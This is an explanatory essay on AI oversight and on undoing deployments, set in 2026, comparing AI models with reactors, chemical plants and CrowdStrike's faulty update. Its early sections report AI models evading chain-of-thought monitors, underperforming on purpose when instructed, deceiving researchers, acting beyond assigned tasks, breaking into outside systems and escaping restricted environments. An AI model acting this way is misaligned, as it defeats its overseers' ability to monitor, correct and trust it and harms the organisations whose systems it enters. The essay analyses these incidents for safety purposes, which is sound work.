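Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check these steps for signs that the model plans to break a rule, as OpenAI could when its long-running model disguised the token. This is useful only if the steps reflect what the model is doing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this kind of monitoring is less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it could escape detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation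 as describing a "substantial decrease".

Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

However, one piece of evidence for that improvement is hard to interpret because it depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor caught. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's trap tests avoid this problem because they recorded what the models did. Sol tried to break into the surrounding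 systems in 56 per cent of those tests. Astra never did, although it may have behaved well because it recognised the trap.

Outside experts were also concerned about Astra's design. It uses looped transformers, which pass the model's internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. This lets the model do more of its work without putting it into words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

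Improving a language model can weaken the monitor used to check it, whereas improving a chemical process does not normally make its thermometers less accurate. The developer therefore needs to test the monitor again with each new version of the model. The developer also needs checks that do not depend on the model's own account of its actions, such as records of the files the model opened and the computers it contacted.

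### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not followed instructions during internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

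This hold point stopped a release. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI acted on its doubts before the model reached the public, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI itself decided both to stop the first release and to go ahead with the second, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time of the second decision.

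## Can a deployment be undone?

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without much disruption because the public had never used it. Once people are using a technology, undoing its deployment involves stopping the system, restoring the earlier state and repairing the harm already done. A company may be able to do some of these but not others. If the solvent factory releases gas that kills a neighbour, the operators may be able to shut it down in minutes and return to 50-kilogram batches within a month, but they cannot undo the death.

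### Reactors and chemical plants

A reactor crew can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting the control rods, but the fuel keeps producing decay heat. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown. Based on the figures in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts gives off 70 megawatts at first, about 20 after an hour and 10 after a day. These figures are approximate, as the formula used earlier for the pilot reactors gives roughly half as much after an hour and after a day. Even at the lower estimate for one day after shutdown, about 5 megawatts, the heat boils away about 8 tonnes of water an hour.

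At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted over the next few days. More than a decade later, parts of the surrounding area were still closed to residents.

A runaway reaction may have no stopping point at all once it has gone far enough, as at T2.

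A plant is also difficult to undo once it has been built, even if it has never had an accident. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island agreed in 1989 to close it after running only low-power tests, largely because local officials believed that residents could not evacuate the island in time. The plant had cost about $6 billion, and customers kept paying for it through their electricity bills for decades. The tests had also made parts of the reactor radioactive, which made it harder to dismantle.

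### Models on the developer's own servers

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier and faster to replace than a chemical reactor. The developer keeps the old version and can direct users' requests back to it. OpenAI began doing this in April 2025, three days after it finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Restoring the older version, however, affected only later conversations. It did not undo any impulsive decision someone had already made with the model's encouragement.

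AI agents leave more behind because they act in other people's systems. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents since the Hugging Face incident. A stolen password remains compromised after an agent is shut down, so each organisation has to work out what the agent did, change its passwords and check its files.

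A developer can repair the damage its AI agents cause only if it learns of the damage. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 that took a long time to come to light. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to find the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In another case, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not be confident that the agents were OpenAI's. When nobody can establish whose agents caused the damage, it is hard to make any developer pay for repairs.

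### The CrowdStrike update

Software on customers' machines is harder to restore than a model on a server. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends the program small files describing new threats. It sent one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

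CrowdStrike's update file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had supplied only 20. When the program looked for the last one, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and Windows crashed. Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update* reports that CrowdStrike had software for checking such files, but a bug let this one through. Earlier files of the same type had worked for months because none had needed the 21st item, so their success was no evidence about this fault.

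CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online later were safe, but the file had already made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many crashed too early in each restart to download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and they needed a recovery key first if the disk was encrypted. Repairing 8 million machines this way, at 15 minutes each, would take 2 million hours, or about 1,000 years of work for one person.

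CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again by 24 July. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives a figure of about 99 per cent for 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Restoring the machines took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. In that time, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

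CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added more deployment stages, with acceptance checks for each update. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. A staged release is especially well suited to catching a fault like this one, because its effects were immediate and obvious.

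CrowdStrike had a reason to send such files to everyone immediately, since customers are exposed to a new kind of attack until the file arrives. It already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but not these files, probably because they seemed too minor to need the same care. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by releasing new models in stages but changing a model's standing instructions for all users at once.

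### Published weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and people then keep copies on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor the model, replace it or switch it off. People with copies can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can take the weights off its website, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

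Even a developer that never publishes its weights can delay public access to an ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a developer withholds a new model because it has a dangerous ability, and open models follow that average, anyone will be able to download a comparable model about four months later.

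The delay could be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, which would put the real gap at seven or eight months. Some open-weight developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, so they may take longer to match a closed model they cannot query. But an average over many abilities is a poor guide to any one of them, and open models could gain a dangerous ability sooner than the average suggests.

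A few months can still be valuable. A company that restricts a model with strong hacking abilities gives software makers time to find and repair flaws in their products, though they also have to get the repairs to users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates containing them.

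Permanent copies also have an advantage. People who rely on an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer decides, whereas the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from its users.

### When people depend on the system

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only one user in 1,000 was still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people.

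OpenAI had met no such resistance when it withdrew the sycophantic version in April 2025, because that version was only days old and few people had become attached to it. By August, many had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. A rollback that is harmless in the first week can therefore hurt people later, and a developer has to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the model running.

Dependence can also be practical. A hospital that has reduced its staff because an AI system reads its scans may be unable to operate safely without it while the developer repairs a fault. The hospital could guard against this by keeping enough people who can read the scans, but that would reduce the savings it bought the system to achieve.

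### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British policy scholar David Collingridge described this as a general problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In its early years, a British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Decades later, the deaths and fumes were obvious, but whole cities depended on cars.

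Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if other technologies might bring greater benefits. By that standard, a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should keep it on its own servers, because it can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published.

The philosophers Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that the dilemma overstates how little people know at the start, because a technology's purposes and potential are often clear enough to assess early, even if its full effects are not. The Browns Ferry fire supports their view, since engineers found the weakness in other reactors as soon as they tested for it. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek made a different criticism in 2019, using the example of Google Glass, which are glasses with a built-in camera. They argued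 that a new technology can change the values by which people judge it, so better forecasts of its effects would not settle whether those effects are good. For example, few people would have counted losing access to a chatbot as a harm before chatbots became popular.

An established technology may also be easier to change than the dilemma implies. Every country eventually removed lead from petrol for cars, but the last did so only in 2021, almost a century after leaded petrol went on sale and after several generations had breathed the lead.

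### Pledges to pause

A developer that can stop a system may still choose not to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

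Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive said "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But Anthropic has promised no delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably when a promise would matter most. It says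 only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have nevertheless paused some training and testing. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic announced the same month that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

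In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired.

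This was better than waiting, because OpenAI ran a test that could fail and acted on the result. But it had nobody independent to judge the repairs. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had corrected every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

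Anthropic's next pause followed a change in its public position. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety projects and better protect its model weights from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop more capable ones.

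Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The writer accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

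The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock then for an unrelated reason. Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, so a company near the front can occasionally tolerate such a delay, but a year-long pause would be much more damaging.

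### Should one developer stop alone?

Anthropic argues against stopping alone because if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

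The solvent company could not defend an unsafe factory by saying that its competitors' factories were worse, because its own factory would still put its neighbours in additional danger. Anthropic's argument is different because it concerns catastrophes that could affect everyone, whichever company causes them, and it assumes that a careful company at the front of the field makes the others safer.

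Much depends on how large that influence is. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would add 1 per cent by continuing. Continuing reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the careless developer's risk to below about 4 per cent. The careful developer might achieve this by publishing safety methods or setting an example, but the competition could also lead the careless developer to take more risks.

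Amodei's evidence that Anthropic is a good influence on other companies comes from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then often take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and finds it plausible, but he objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even its own standards badly inadequate. Neither has measured which influence is stronger.

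The competitive argument is much weaker against a short pause to repair a known fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused this way without waiting for their competitors, and neither has visibly lost its leading position. Every developer can also make the competitive argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

A law could solve that problem by making all of them wait. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license and, according to Tech Trenches, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to build the next one. An American law would not automatically bind Chinese developers, which publish many of the best open-weight models. Unless China adopted similar rules, the law might gain no more than the several months by which Chinese developers trail American ones.

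### Physical plant and AI compared

| System | Stopping it | Restoring the earlier state | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction ends in seconds, but the fuel needs cooling long afterwards | Years of dismantling, with the construction money already spent | Illness and contaminated land |
| Runaway chemical reaction | Often impossible once it is under way | The company has to rebuild the plant | Deaths, injuries and damage nearby |
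| CrowdStrike's file | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days, with much of the work by hand | Cancelled flights and postponed operations |
| AI model on its developer's servers | Quick, once the developer decides to act | Quick, unless users have come to depend on the newer model | Decisions people made on its advice |
| AI agents in other organisations' systems | Quick, once somebody notices them | Each organisation has to find and reverse the changes | Stolen or published information |
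| Published weights | Impossible once people have copies | Impossible | Anything people do with the copies |
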